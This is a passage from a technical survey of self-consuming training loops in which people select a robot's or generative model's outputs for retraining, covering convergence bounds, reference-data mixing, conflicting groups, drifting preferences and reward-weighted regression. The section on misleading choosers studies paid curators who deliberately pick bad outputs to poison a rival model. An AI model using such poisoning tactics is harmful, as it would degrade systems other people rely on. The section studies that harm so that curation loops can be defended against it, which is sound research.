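Theorem 2.4 limits how far the robot can move from the reference distribution. If the loop starts at $p_{ref}$ and $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, then in every round

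$$D(p_t\,\|\,p_{ref}) \leq -\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big).$$

The proof uses only the fact that a $K$-choice weight never exceeds $K$. If no trajectory is currently more than $B$ times as likely as under $p_{ref}$, then none can be more than $(1 + \lambda K B)/(1+\lambda)$ times as likely in the next round. This bound equals $B$ when $B = 1/(1 - \lambda(K-1))$, so the ratio never exceeds that value in any later round. For pairwise choice with two parts of reference data to one part of curated data, $B$ is 2 and the divergence is at most 0.69.

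That limit is a problem for task transfer. In the Ant experiment of Jing and colleagues, if the original demonstrations run in all directions equally often and the user wants only directions within a ten-degree range, the runs she wants make up 1/36 of the reference data. With $B = 2$, their share cannot exceed 5.6%, however long she continues. Here, reference data from the basic task keeps the loop stable by preventing the robot from learning the new task. The limit is much less restrictive when the reference data already contains many of the runs she wants.

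Ferbach and colleagues' experiments used more curated data than the theorem covers. With the Gaussian mixture, they combined pairwise choice with equal parts of real and selected points. This gives $\lambda = 1$, where the bound becomes infinite, but the points did not collapse onto one centre. On CIFAR-10 they set $\lambda = 1/2$ and again rewarded classifier confidence. The class proportions stayed approximately equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Keeping 2,500 of 50,000 images corresponds to choosing one image out of 20, for which the theorem requires $\lambda$ below 1/19, or a reference share above 95%. Their loop was stable with a share of 67%.

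### When the mixed loop has a single limit

Distributions that stay within a bounded distance of $p_{ref}$ may still not converge, since they could keep moving within that bound. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) study convergence in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, distinguishing four regimes by whether the loop uses reference data and whether $K$ is finite.

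| Reference data | $K$ | Where the loop ends | Main condition | Effect of a small reward change on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Finite | Starting distribution restricted to the best trajectories | The best trajectories have positive probability at the start | Can be complete |
| None | Infinite | The same | The same | Can be complete |
| Share $\alpha$ | Finite | A unique fixed point, with no explicit formula | $\alpha > (K-1)/K$ | At most proportional to the change |
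| Share $\alpha$ | Infinite | A unique fixed point, with a formula | Any $\alpha > 0$ if the best trajectories have positive reference probability and costs are bounded | Vanishes as the change does |

For finite $K$ with reference data, Zhao and colleagues show that the update is a contraction in total variation when $\alpha > (K-1)/K$. If two distributions $p$ and $q$ are a distance $d$ apart, one can draw a trajectory from each so that the two differ with probability only $d$. Two batches of $K$ trajectories then differ with probability at most $Kd$. When the batches are identical, the user's picks have the same distribution, so the distributions of her picks are at most $Kd$ apart overall. Mixing in reference data reduces this bound to $K(1-\alpha)d$. The condition on $\alpha$ makes the factor $\rho = K(1-\alpha)$ less than 1, so the loop converges to the same limit from every starting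 distribution, and the distance to the limit shrinks at least as fast as $\rho^t$.

This argument works for any user whose choice depends only on the batch in front of her and random noise, whether or not she follows the Luce rule. The noise can be larger for some trajectories than for others. Zhao and colleagues assume that the noise has the same distribution for every trajectory and leave open the case where it differs, but the argument appears to cover that case for this theorem.

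Their condition is the same as that of Ferbach and colleagues. Since $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$,

$$\lambda < \frac{1}{K-1} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1 + \lambda < \frac{K}{K-1} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha > \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

In both proofs, the threshold is the reference share at which mixing outweighs the largest possible effect of one selection, which is to multiply a trajectory's probability by $K$. The reference share must exceed 50% for a choice between two trajectories, 75% for a choice among four and 95% for a choice among 20. Above the threshold, the loop eventually loses every trajectory that is missing from the reference data, even if the user strongly prefers it. Selection multiplies the total probability of these trajectories by at most $K$, and mixing then multiplies it by $1-\alpha$, so the total shrinks by at least the factor $\rho$ each round.

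The required share approaches 100% as $K$ grows, which seems excessive if the user's preferences are weak. For bounded rewards, Wei and colleagues replace the factor $K$ with $2e^{2s}(2 + e^{2s})$, where $s$ is the sharpness of the user's choices. With fixed preferences, the loop then has a unique limit whenever the curated share times this new factor is below 1, whatever $K$ is. At $s = 1$ the new factor is about 139, so it improves on $K$ only when the user compares at least 139 trajectories at once. At $s = 0.1$ it is 7.9.

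### The limit for infinite $K$

Zhao and colleagues obtain an explicit answer when $K$ is infinite. The weight is then $u(\tau)/\mathbb{E}_p[u]$, and solving the fixed-point equation for $p_*$ gives

$$p_*(\tau) = \frac{\alpha\,p_{ref}(\tau)}{1 - (1-\alpha)\,u(\tau)/c}, \qquad c = \mathbb{E}_{p_*}[u].$$

The number $c$ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The convergence proof uses the Hilbert projective metric, which compares the largest and smallest ratios between two distributions and ignores overall scale. In this metric, the distance to the fixed point never grows and provably tends to zero. Total variation is unsuitable for the proof because the distance may grow in some rounds.

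In the three-trajectory example, suppose the reference distribution is uniform and $\alpha$ is one half. Then $c$ is 0.697, and in the limit the trajectories with costs 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.589, 0.226 and 0.185. Starting from the uniform distribution, the expected cost falls from 1 to 0.712, 0.629 and 0.606 in the first three rounds and converges to 0.596. Without reference data, it would fall to 0.425 after one round and continue towards zero.

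Reference data gives the loop a unique limit but removes the guarantee that every round lowers the expected cost. A robot that starts out better than the limit gets worse. If it starts out always producing the best trajectory, its expected cost rises from 0 to 0.5 in the first mixed round and to 0.571 in the second, and again settles at 0.596. If the robot instead starts from the reference distribution, the average of $u$ always stays above its starting value.

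The limit also differs from the target distribution. Taking $-\log p_*$ as the cost gives a gap of 0.96 between the best and middle trajectories, which is nearly right, but a gap of only 0.20 between the middle and worst, where the true gap is 1. Rearranging the formula shows that $u(\tau)$ is proportional to $1 - \alpha\,p_{ref}(\tau)/p_*(\tau)$, so someone who knows the reference share and both distributions can recover the true cost up to a constant, at least when $K$ is infinite and refitting is exact.

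Reference data cannot correct a selection rule that favours the wrong trajectories. In the example where the robot ended up producing only C, we can mix in an equal amount of basic-task demonstrations every round. The same formula, with $\exp(-C_h)$ in place of $u$, then gives a limit of 39% A, 21% B and 40% C. The expected target cost at this limit is 0.996, compared with 0.387 for the untrained robot.

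When the best trajectories have zero reference probability, as with continuous costs, the formula may require a minimum reference share. The share must exceed

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{ref}\left[\frac{u_*}{u_* - u}\right]\right)^{-1}.$$

If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expectation is infinite and any positive share is enough. If the density of costs is $2x$ on the same range, which makes near-perfect trajectories rare, the share must exceed 39%. Below this value, the probabilities in the formula add up to less than one for every admissible $c$. The remaining probability would have to be at exactly the minimum cost, where the reference distribution has none.

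### Small changes in the reward

A user's choices may follow a slightly different cost from the one she would endorse on reflection. Zhao and colleagues show that, without reference data, such an error can shift the robot's final distribution over trajectories as far as possible. Suppose two trajectories have costs 0 and 0.01 and start out equally likely. The loop ends with only the first. If the cost of the second falls by 0.02, the loop ends with only the second, and the total variation distance between the two limits is 1, the maximum. They prove that a suitable change of size $\eta$ always has this effect when some non-optimal trajectories have costs within $\eta$ of the minimum. When costs are continuous, such trajectories usually exist for every $\eta$.

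This instability occurs in the limit and may take many rounds to appear. After ten rounds with infinite $K$, the loop in the example produces the first trajectory 52.5% of the time with the original costs and 47.5% with the changed ones, so the two distributions are still only 0.05 apart. Near-ties like this hardly matter if the process stops after ten rounds. They also matter less to the user than the distance of 1 in the limit suggests, since ending at the wrong trajectory raises her cost by at most 0.01.

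With a reference share above $(K-1)/K$, Zhao and colleagues bound the distance between the original and changed loops in every round, and in the limit, by

$$\frac{\eta\,\rho}{4(1-\rho)}.$$

For pairwise choice and a reference share of 75%, $\rho$ is one half, and a reward change of up to 0.02 moves the robot's distribution by at most 0.005. The bound grows without limit as the reference share falls towards the threshold. For infinite $K$ with reference data, they prove that the effect disappears as the reward change shrinks, provided the reference share meets a slightly stronger condition, but they give no rate.

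### Below the threshold

Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges when $K$ is finite and the reference share is at or below $(K-1)/K$. They ask whether convergence slows at the threshold, perhaps from a geometric rate, or whether it may fail there. They also note that the required share rises towards 100% as $K$ grows, yet almost any share can be enough when $K$ is infinite. The finite-$K$ condition may therefore be much stricter than necessary in ordinary cases.

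The three-trajectory example supports this suspicion. It uses pairwise choice and a reference share of exactly one half, so the theorem does not apply. The loop still converges from the uniform distribution to probabilities of 0.481, 0.298 and 0.222, which give an expected cost of 0.741. Each round removes about 47% of the remaining distance.

However, the threshold cannot be lowered for every case, because below it the limit may depend on the start. Suppose an excellent trajectory beats all others in nearly every comparison but is missing from the reference data, and the others all have the same cost. Suppose also that the reference share is 25% and the choice is pairwise. If the robot produces the excellent trajectory with probability $x$, a pair contains it with probability $1 - (1-x)^2$, so the next probability is about $0.75\,(2x - x^2)$, which has fixed points at 0 and 2/3. The robot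 will never learn the trajectory if it never produces it, but if it starts out producing it even once in a million runs, it will end up producing it two thirds of the time. With a larger $K$ and a sufficiently good trajectory, the same construction gives two limits for any reference share below $(K-1)/K$. This example has only one limit if the reference data contains even a few copies of the excellent trajectory. It remains unproved whether the same is true for longer lists of trajectories with different costs, and whether the loop always converges.

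## Choosers who disagree, contradict themselves or change

The results so far assume that one fixed cost function explains every choice, apart from random mistakes. Real choices can break this assumption because a user's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), different users can want different things, some people may choose badly on purpose, and preferences can change with what people see.

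### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a user compares trajectories in pairs and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8. She might do this if she notices speed in one pair and smoothness in another. No cost function can produce these preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a probability of 0.8 means a cost gap of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. B would then cost 1.39 more than A, C 1.39 more than B, and A 1.39 more than C, so A would cost about 4.16 more than itself.

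The loop still runs, because refitting needs only the trajectories she picks. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the three shares. In pairwise selection the weight of A is $2(0.5a + 0.8b + 0.2c)$, which equals $1 + 0.6(b-c)$ because the shares add up to one. One round therefore gives

$$a' = a\,[1 + 0.6(b-c)], \quad b' = b\,[1+0.6(c-a)], \quad c' = c\,[1+0.6(a-b)].$$

Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.53, 0.246 and 0.224. If the loop continues, C overtakes A in round 5, B overtakes C in round 12, and A regains the lead in round 20.

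Equal shares are a fixed point, but the loop moves away from them. The differences in the three weights cancel, so the weights always add up to 3 and average 1. Their geometric mean cannot exceed their arithmetic mean, so their product is at most 1. Each round multiplies $abc$ by this product, so $abc$ never rises. In the first round it falls from 0.0300 to 0.0292. It stays the same only if all three weights are 1, which requires equal shares, or if one trajectory is already missing. Since $abc$ is largest at equal shares, a loop that starts anywhere else spirals outwards and $abc$ falls towards zero.

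No cost is sure to fall as the loop runs. If the robot produces only A and C, the loop ends with C, so for the expected cost never to rise, C's cost must be no higher than A's. By the same reasoning for the other two pairs, B's cost must be no higher than C's, and A's no higher than B's. All three costs must then be equal, so the expected cost stays constant.

The spiral slows as it widens. When A dominates, each round multiplies C's small share by about 1.6 and B's by about 0.4, so each trajectory's spell of dominance eventually lasts about 1.95 times as long as the spell before it. With finite batches and exact refitting, the loop eventually loses the rarest trajectory permanently. If B disappears, the loop ends with C, and if C disappears, it ends with A, so the final trajectory depends on chance. A reference share above one half still guarantees a single limit here, because the proof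 does not depend on the Luce rule.

A circle can also arise when every individual is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank trajectories A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and a random person judges each pair. Then A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, and the product argument applies to it with 1/3 in place of 0.6.

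### Groups that want different things

Two groups with opposed preferences can have a more stable effect. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a loop in which a member of group 1 judges a batch with probability $q$ and a member of group 2 judges it otherwise. Each picks by the Luce rule using the group's own cost, $C_1$ or $C_2$. Zhao and colleagues let raters differ only by random noise around a shared cost, whereas these groups share none. When $K$ is very large, the update is

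$$p'(\tau) = p(\tau)\left[q\,\frac{e^{-C_1(\tau)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-C_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{-C_2(\tau)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-C_2}]}\right].$$

Let $S_1$ contain the trajectories whose cost to group 1 is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, and define $S_2$ likewise for group 2. Falahati and colleagues assume that the two sets do not overlap and that the robot starts with some probability on each. They also assume that every trajectory outside both sets has a weight below a fixed $\rho < 1$ in every round, so the total probability of those trajectories shrinks geometrically.

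The final split depends on how much each group dislikes the other's favourites. Let $\Delta_1$ be the gap such that group 1 puts everything in $S_2$ at least $\Delta_1 - \varepsilon$ above its minimum cost. The *leakage* $\kappa_1 = \exp(-(\Delta_1 - 2\varepsilon))$ then limits how strongly group 1's choices can support $S_2$ relative to $S_1$, and $\kappa_2$ does the same for group 2. If $\kappa_1 < q < 1-\kappa_2$, the share of $S_1$ eventually stays between

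$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}.$$

The loop thus avoids collapse when each group's share of the choices exceeds its leakage, and a small group can meet this condition if its preferences are strong enough. For example, suppose each group has one favourite trajectory and assigns the other group's favourite a cost 2 units higher. If group 1 makes 70% of the choices, the bounds imply that its favourite makes up between 65% and 81% of the robot's behaviour. Solving the fixed-point equation gives 76%, somewhat more than the group's 70% share of the choices.

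This protection depends on large batches. With pairwise choice, the majority's favourite wins most comparisons between the two favourites, whatever their current shares, so the minority's favourite dies out. With larger batches, members of the minority can still find their favourite among the options when it is rare. But when they choose, they can multiply its share by at most $K$, so they must make more than $1/K$ of the choices if the majority never picks it. The table gives the smallest share of choices a group must make to keep its favourite from dying out once it is rare, assuming exact refitting and the same cost gap for both groups.

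| Options shown | Cost gap 1 | Cost gap 2 | Very large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 38% | 31% | 25% |
| 20 | 29% | 16% | 5% |
| No limit | 27% | 12% | 0% |

The assumption about trajectories outside both sets rules out attractive compromises. Suppose two equal groups have very different favourites, and each group assigns a third trajectory a cost $m$ higher than that of its own favourite. When the robot divides its runs equally between the favourites, the compromise has a weight of about $2e^{-m}$. If $m$ is below $\log 2$, or 0.69, this weight exceeds 1 and the compromise eventually takes over completely. If $m$ is larger, the compromise dies out and the loop preserves diversity, even when both groups would be much better off with the compromise. For example, with a gap of 10 between the favourites and $m = 1$, the even split adds an average of 5 to each group's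 cost relative to its favourite, while the compromise would add 1. Nobody can check the assumption in advance, because it refers to distributions that the loop has yet to produce.

The paper calls the split a weighted Nash bargaining solution. In Nash's theory, two parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement, and the weights are exponents on those gains. If a fraction $x$ of the runs comes from group 1's set, group 1's gain is proportional to $x$ and group 2's to $1-x$. The weighted product is then proportional to $x^q(1-x)^{1-q}$, which is largest at $x = q$. This proof compares only mixtures of the two sets. In the example with a compromise, each group gains 5 from the even split and 9 from the compromise, so the compromise would rank higher by Nash's criterion if the comparison included it.

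Falahati and colleagues tested the idea on points from two Gaussians, each with its own reward. The loop kept both clusters when the two best points were far apart, but collapsed to a region between them when the distance was below about 2. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 loop of Ferbach and colleagues, with each group preferring one class of image. They measured diversity by the entropy of the class proportions, which would be 2.30 for ten equally common classes and 0.69 for two.

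| Preferences | Entropy | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 100.0 |
| Two, split 30:70 | 0.04 | 83.2 |
| Two, split 40:60 | 0.79 | 80.2 |
| Two, equal | 1.10 | 77.6 |
| Three, equal | 1.36 | 64.2 |
| Five, equal | 1.69 | 35.9 |

Diversity and realism improved as the number of equally weighted preferences grew, but a group that made 30% of the choices preserved almost nothing. Each loop kept one image in 20, so the model predicts that such a group would keep its favourite class unless its preference was weak. The model leaves out the generator's training errors, which may have removed the rarer class.

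In another test, GPT-2, a small language model, was retrained on its own text while two groups preferred different lengths. Its output lengths stayed more varied when the preferred lengths were farther apart. This is evidence against collapse to a single compromise length, but the measure was again entropy, which cannot distinguish two clusters of lengths from a broad spread between them.

### Choosers who mislead

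Suppose there is one true cost $C$ and some choosers work against it. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival's next model learns from those outputs. A fraction $\phi$ of the choices then follow a false cost $\tilde C$. The update has the same form as with two groups, but only $C$ counts when judging the result.

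Write $u = e^{-C}$ and $\tilde u = e^{-\tilde C}$. For infinite $K$, the covariance identity gives the change in the average of $u$ exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p'}[u] - \mathbb{E}_p[u] = (1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(u)}{\mathbb{E}_p[u]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(u,\tilde u)}{\mathbb{E}_p[\tilde u]}.$$

The honest choosers always contribute a gain to the average. If the covariance between the true and false rewards is positive or zero, the misleading choosers do no harm, so the average still improves. If the covariance is negative, they contribute a loss, which may outweigh the gain. Wei and Zhang state a similar lemma for any $K$, which gives upper and lower bounds on the change instead of its exact value.

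If the covariance is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed but can still occur. Suppose three equally common trajectories have true costs 0, 1 and 2, and the misleading choosers act as if the costs were 2, 1 and 0. The average of $u$ still rises in the first round if fewer than 54% of the choosers mislead, but the expected cost falls only if fewer than 50% do. With 52%, the average of $u$ therefore rises even though the expected cost does not fall.

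The lemma's lower bound can be wrong when $K$ is small. It divides the covariance by the smallest value of $\tilde u$, which exaggerates the gain when the covariance is positive, and it can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the robot produces X in 1% of its runs and Y and Z in 49.5% each. Their true costs are 0, 2 and 0, and their false costs are 0, 5 and 7. The covariance is positive because X costs 0 under both functions and has by far the largest $\tilde u$. But a round of pairwise choice can at most double the share of X, to 2%. The comparisons between Y and Z matter much more, and in those the misleading choosers prefer Y, which has the higher true cost. If they make 60% of the choices, the expected true cost rises from 0.99 to 1.06. For finite $K$, the covariance between $u$ and the actual selection weight determines the gain.

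Adding real data may not be enough to protect the loop from misleading choosers. Wei and Zhang prove a lower bound on the average of $u$ when every round includes real data and a constant fraction of choosers are misleading. When the covariance can be negative, this bound lies below the average for the real data, so it no longer guarantees any improvement over that data. The bound does not show that harm will occur, but harm is possible. For example, suppose that costs of 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, $K$ is infinite and 80% of the choosers reverse the costs. One round then raises the expected cost from 1 to 1.35. If half of the training set is real data, the expected cost still rises, but only to 1.17.

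In their experiments on CIFAR-10, airplanes had the highest reward and each later class had a lower one, down to trucks. With honest answers, the generator produced more and more airplanes. When the experimenters flipped 20% of the pairwise answers, choosing the flips to do the most damage, it produced mostly horses, ships and trucks. The average reward fell steadily, but image quality did not decline much. With the same number of random flips, the reward rose at first and then fluctuated, and results varied widely between runs.

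Flipping a fifth of the answers could reverse the outcome in the experiments. This may be because reward models learned from the answers and then selected the images, so one flipped answer could influence many selections, whereas misleading choosers in the theory affect only their own. When real photographs made up part of each training set, the class proportions moved towards those of the photographs, but not towards the classes that honest users preferred.

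### Preferences that follow the output

People who see a great deal of one kind of output may come to like it. Wei and colleagues, whose bounds on $K$-choice selection appeared earlier, built their model to study this effect. Each trajectory has a feature vector $v(\tau)$ of length 1, and the user has a preference vector $w$ of length at most 1. Her cost for a trajectory is $-w \cdot v(\tau)$, so she likes trajectories whose features point in the same direction as $w$. After each round, her preference moves towards the average features of the robot's new output:

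$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[v].$$

The number $\beta$ sets how quickly she adapts.

Suppose two trajectories, A and B, have perpendicular features, the user likes them equally, and the robot produces A 60% of the time. If her preference is fixed, selection favors neither trajectory and their shares never change. If seeing a trajectory more often makes her like it even slightly more, she comes to prefer A, her choices raise its share, and the loop ends with A alone. Had the robot started with 60% B, it would have ended with B alone. The robot's arbitrary starting point therefore determines her final taste. Either result is perfect by that taste, so her satisfaction doesn't show whether the loop served her original wish.

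Without reference data, each trajectory in a finite list has an equilibrium in which the robot produces only that trajectory and the user's preference equals its features. The lock-in theorem of Wei and colleagues gives conditions that guarantee the loop ends at such a point. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest value of $1 - v(\tau)\cdot v(\tau')$ over all rivals $\tau'$ of the winner $\tau$. If the user's preference starts within $\gamma/4$ of the winner's features, and the rivals' combined share starts below both $\gamma/8$ and a second limit that depends on $K$ and the sharpness of choice, then the rivals' share shrinks geometrically to zero.

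The theorem proves that a trajectory with almost complete dominance keeps it. This is weaker than the paper's summary, which suggests that even a slight advantage decides the outcome. Since $\gamma$ is at most 2, the winner must start with more than three quarters of the robot's behaviour, or more than seven eighths if the features are perpendicular. Even almost complete dominance does not sustain itself if two trajectories have identical features, because any mixture of the two is also an equilibrium.

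In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a user who initially preferred airplanes led the generator from about 10% airplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds, and one who preferred cats led it to cats. But because $\beta$ was only 0.01, each user's original preference still made up 82% of their preference vector after 20 rounds. A user with a fixed taste for airplanes would have produced much the same result. The experiment therefore shows that different preferences produce different collapses, but it provides little evidence about drift.

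Reference data can remove the dependence on the start. Let $1-\alpha$ be the share of curated data and $s$ the sharpness of choice. Wei and colleagues prove that the robot and the user together converge to a unique equilibrium if

$$(1-\alpha)\left[2e^{2s}(2+e^{2s}) + 4s\,e^{4s}\right] < 1.$$

Drifting preferences add the second term in the brackets, which tightens the condition. The speed of adaptation $\beta$ does not appear in the condition, so it affects how fast the pair settles but not whether the theorem applies. The condition is very strict. At $s = 0.1$ it allows 12% curated data, and at $s = 1$ only 0.3%. The experiments used 10% curated data at $s = 5$, where the condition allows less than one part in ten billion. The class proportions nevertheless stayed near those of the reference data for both starting preferences.

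For small $K$, the coupling argument of Zhao and colleagues gives a milder condition. A change of size $\delta$ in the user's preference shifts the distribution of her picks by at most $s\delta/2$, and adding this effect to their proof gives $(1-\alpha)(K+s) < 1$. With pairwise choice ($K = 2$) and $s = 5$, this condition allows up to 14% of the data to be curated.

Wei and colleagues also ask which reference data would keep rare kinds of output from disappearing. They plan for the worst case, in which the user never picks those kinds, so the reference data alone must supply the required minimum. With 33% reference data, keeping four image classes at 8% each requires drawing almost all of that data from the four classes. After 20 rounds, each class made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the output. With 50% reference data spread evenly over all ten classes, each of the four fell below 8%.

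### Models that train on each other's output

A model may also learn from outputs that another model produced for other users. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that each retrain on a mixture of real data, their own output and the other's, some of it curated. If both use enough real data, the pair converges to a unique stable point. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards everywhere in the parameters by at least a fixed amount. Neural network losses do not generally meet this condition.

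Convergence does not guarantee that curation helps. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for how the final reward changes when one model trains on more curated data. The change depends on the direction in which the curated data shifts that model, and on how the other model transforms this shift before passing it back. In their example, a text model and an image model influence each other, and more curation lowers the text model's reward. But the influence is so strong (one eigenvalue of the coupling matrix is about $-1.64$) that repeated training would move the pair away from the stable point.

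The effect can occur without such instability. Suppose curation raises a text model's clarity by 1 unit and lowers its accuracy by 2. An image model learns from the text, and its output lowers the text model's clarity by 0.9 for each unit of lost accuracy. The two models settle after a few rounds with the text model's clarity down by 0.8, even though the users who curated the text always chose the clearer versions. Zhang and colleagues found a related effect in a simulation with 24-dimensional Gaussian models. With weak coupling, more curation of one model's data raised the reward of both. With strong coupling, it still raised the curated model's reward but lowered the other's.

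## From selected trajectories back to a policy and a cost

Most of the results so far assume exact refitting, meaning that the robot's next batch has the same distribution as the trajectories the user kept. Jing and colleagues need this assumption for their fourth premise, that refitting carries the improvement from each selection into the next round. They also use refitting to extract a cost function.

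The simplest way to refit is *behavioural cloning*, in which the policy learns to take each action in each state as often as it occurs in the kept trajectories. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this from inverse reinforcement learning. Even perfect copying can lose the gain from selection if the environment is random.

### Selection favours luck

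Suppose a robot chooses once between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always costs 3. The gamble costs 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, so it costs 9 on average. The robot starts by choosing each action half the time, and the user keeps each finished run with a probability proportional to $\exp(-C)$, where $C$ is the run's cost.

| Run | Before selection | Among kept runs | After refitting |
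|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| Gamble, won | 5% | 66.7% | 6.7% |
| Gamble, lost | 45% | under 0.1% | 60.1% |
| Expected cost | 6.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

The kept runs are much better than the original batch. But almost all the gambles among them won, and the robot can copy the decision to gamble but not the luck. It now gambles 67% of the time, and its expected cost has risen from 6 to 7. If the loop continues, the odds of gambling double every round and the expected cost approaches 9.

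For a single decision, one round of selection and exact copying gives

$$\pi'(a) \propto \pi(a)\,\mathbb{E}[w \mid a],$$

where the average is over everything that can happen after action $a$. The loop therefore favours the action with the highest average weight, which need not have the lowest average cost. With exponential weights, it treats an action as if it cost $-\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-C} \mid a]$. This is 2.3 for the gamble, less than the 3 of the safe action.

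If costs follow a normal distribution, this expression equals the average cost minus half the variance. A running gait with an average cost of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1 would then score lower, and so be preferred, over a steadier one with an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Luck matters more when the user's choices are sharper, which is equivalent to scaling up every cost. Doubling the costs doubles the difference between the averages but quadruples the variances.

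Milder selection does less damage. If the user picks from pairs by the Luce rule, the expected cost falls from 6 to 4.8, because a pair rarely contains a winning gamble. With 20 options it falls only to about 5.8, and with 30 it rises to about 6.2. Keeping the best half of the batch lowers the expected cost to 3.6, but keeping only the best 5% leaves only winning gambles, so the refitted robot always gambles. In a deterministic environment, stronger selection would have lowered the cost more.

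### Weights that are linear in cost

The problem disappears if the weight is a linear function of the cost. Suppose the user keeps each run with a probability proportional to $10 - C$. The safe action then has a weight of 7. The gamble has a weight of 10 when it wins and 0 when it loses, so its expected weight is 1. The refitted robot gambles one time in eight, and its expected cost falls to 3.75.

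*Reward-weighted regression* is a reinforcement-learning method built on this kind of weight. In each round, the learner samples runs from its policy and fits a new policy to the actions it took, weighting each action by the reward that followed. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, show that the exact update is

$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s) = \pi_n(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q_n(s,a)}{V_n(s)}.$$

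Here $Q_n(s,a)$ is the average total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy from then on, and $V_n(s)$ is the average of $Q_n$ over the policy's actions. If the robot uses the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards, its average reward is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q_n^2]}{V_n} = V_n + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q_n)}{V_n},$$

which is never less than $V_n$. By a standard argument, using the new policy at every step is then at least as good. In the example, the rewards $10 - C$ give $Q$ values of 7 and 1, a value of 4 and a variance of 9. The gain is 9/4, which is exactly the fall from 6 to 3.75.

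As in the selection loop, improvement alone doesn't identify the limit. Štrupl and colleagues show that the limiting values satisfy Bellman's optimality equation, which only the optimal values do. Their proof covers both finite and continuous sets of states and actions. It requires strictly positive rewards, exact knowledge of $Q$ and $V$, a policy that can represent any distribution, and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. With finitely many states and actions, the shortfall from the optimal value shrinks geometrically. In the example, the odds of gambling fall sevenfold each round, so the expected cost is 3.12 after two rounds.

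Rewards must be positive, so the learner usually has to add a constant to them, which slows improvement. Weights of $20 - C$ would lower the expected cost only to 5.36 in the first round, and weights of $100 - C$ only to 5.90. Exponential weights are popular partly because they are always positive and need no such constant. An earlier paper on reward-weighted regression claimed that transforming rewards in this way leaves the best policy unchanged. Štrupl and colleagues disprove this with an example of two actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The first is better on average, but when each reward $r$ is replaced with $3^r$, the averages are 3 and 3.67, so the second looks better.

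A user who keeps whole runs also weights each action by the reward that came before it. With linear weights this only slows the improvement, because the earlier reward is the same on average for every action in a given state and so acts as another constant. But there is little reason to expect people's choices to produce linear weights. The rejection-sampling rule and the Luce rule with many options both give exponential weights, so the convergence proof for reward-weighted regression does not extend to them in a random environment.

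### When the kept runs match a policy

The first lemma in the paper by Jing and colleagues correctly states that if an expert policy produced the demonstrations and the environment has not changed, running the same policy again gives trajectories with the same distribution. This covers the first round, when the demonstrations come from the basic task. From the second round on, the demonstrations are the trajectories the user kept, and in a random environment there may be no policy that could have produced them. In the example, over 99.9% of the gambles in the kept runs win, but no policy wins more than 10% of its gambles.

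In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, refitting the policy to the selected runs can preserve the full gain from selection. The expected cost of a policy depends only on how often it takes each action in each state at each time step, and an exact fit preserves these frequencies. Refitting may still change which actions occur together. Suppose a run has two steps, each either good (cost 0) or bad (cost 1), all four combinations are equally common, and the user drops only the runs with two bad steps. If the refitted policy does not remember its first step, each step is bad with probability 1/3, so one run in nine again has two bad steps. The expected cost is 2/3 for both the kept runs and the refitted policy, although their distributions differ.

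MuJoCo, the simulator that Jing and colleagues used, calculates the next state from the current state and action without randomness, so their experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem of luck. A real robot on uneven ground would face that problem.

The maximum-entropy model has the same difficulty. Its version for random environments multiplies $\exp(-C)$ by the probability of the state changes. In the example, this gives winning gambles a probability of 67%, which no policy can achieve. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) instead uses the *maximum causal entropy* model, which averages the cost over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. In a single decision, the policy then chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-\mathbb{E}[C \mid a])$, and the robot gambles 0.25% of the time. The two models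 agree when the environment is deterministic.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar gap between two ways of inferring a cost. Maximum likelihood chooses the cost whose policy makes the demonstrated actions most likely. *Min-max* inverse reinforcement learning, on which adversarial methods build, chooses the cost under which the demonstrations come closest to the best achievable balance of low cost and high entropy. The two give the same answer with unlimited data from an expert policy, and in a deterministic environment they also agree on any finite dataset. In a random environment, their losses differ by the sum, over the steps of each run, of how much better or worse each state change turned out than its average. This sum averages to zero as the number of expert runs grows, but not if a user selects the lucky runs, so more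 data would not remove the disagreement after selection.

### How much refitting error the loop can absorb

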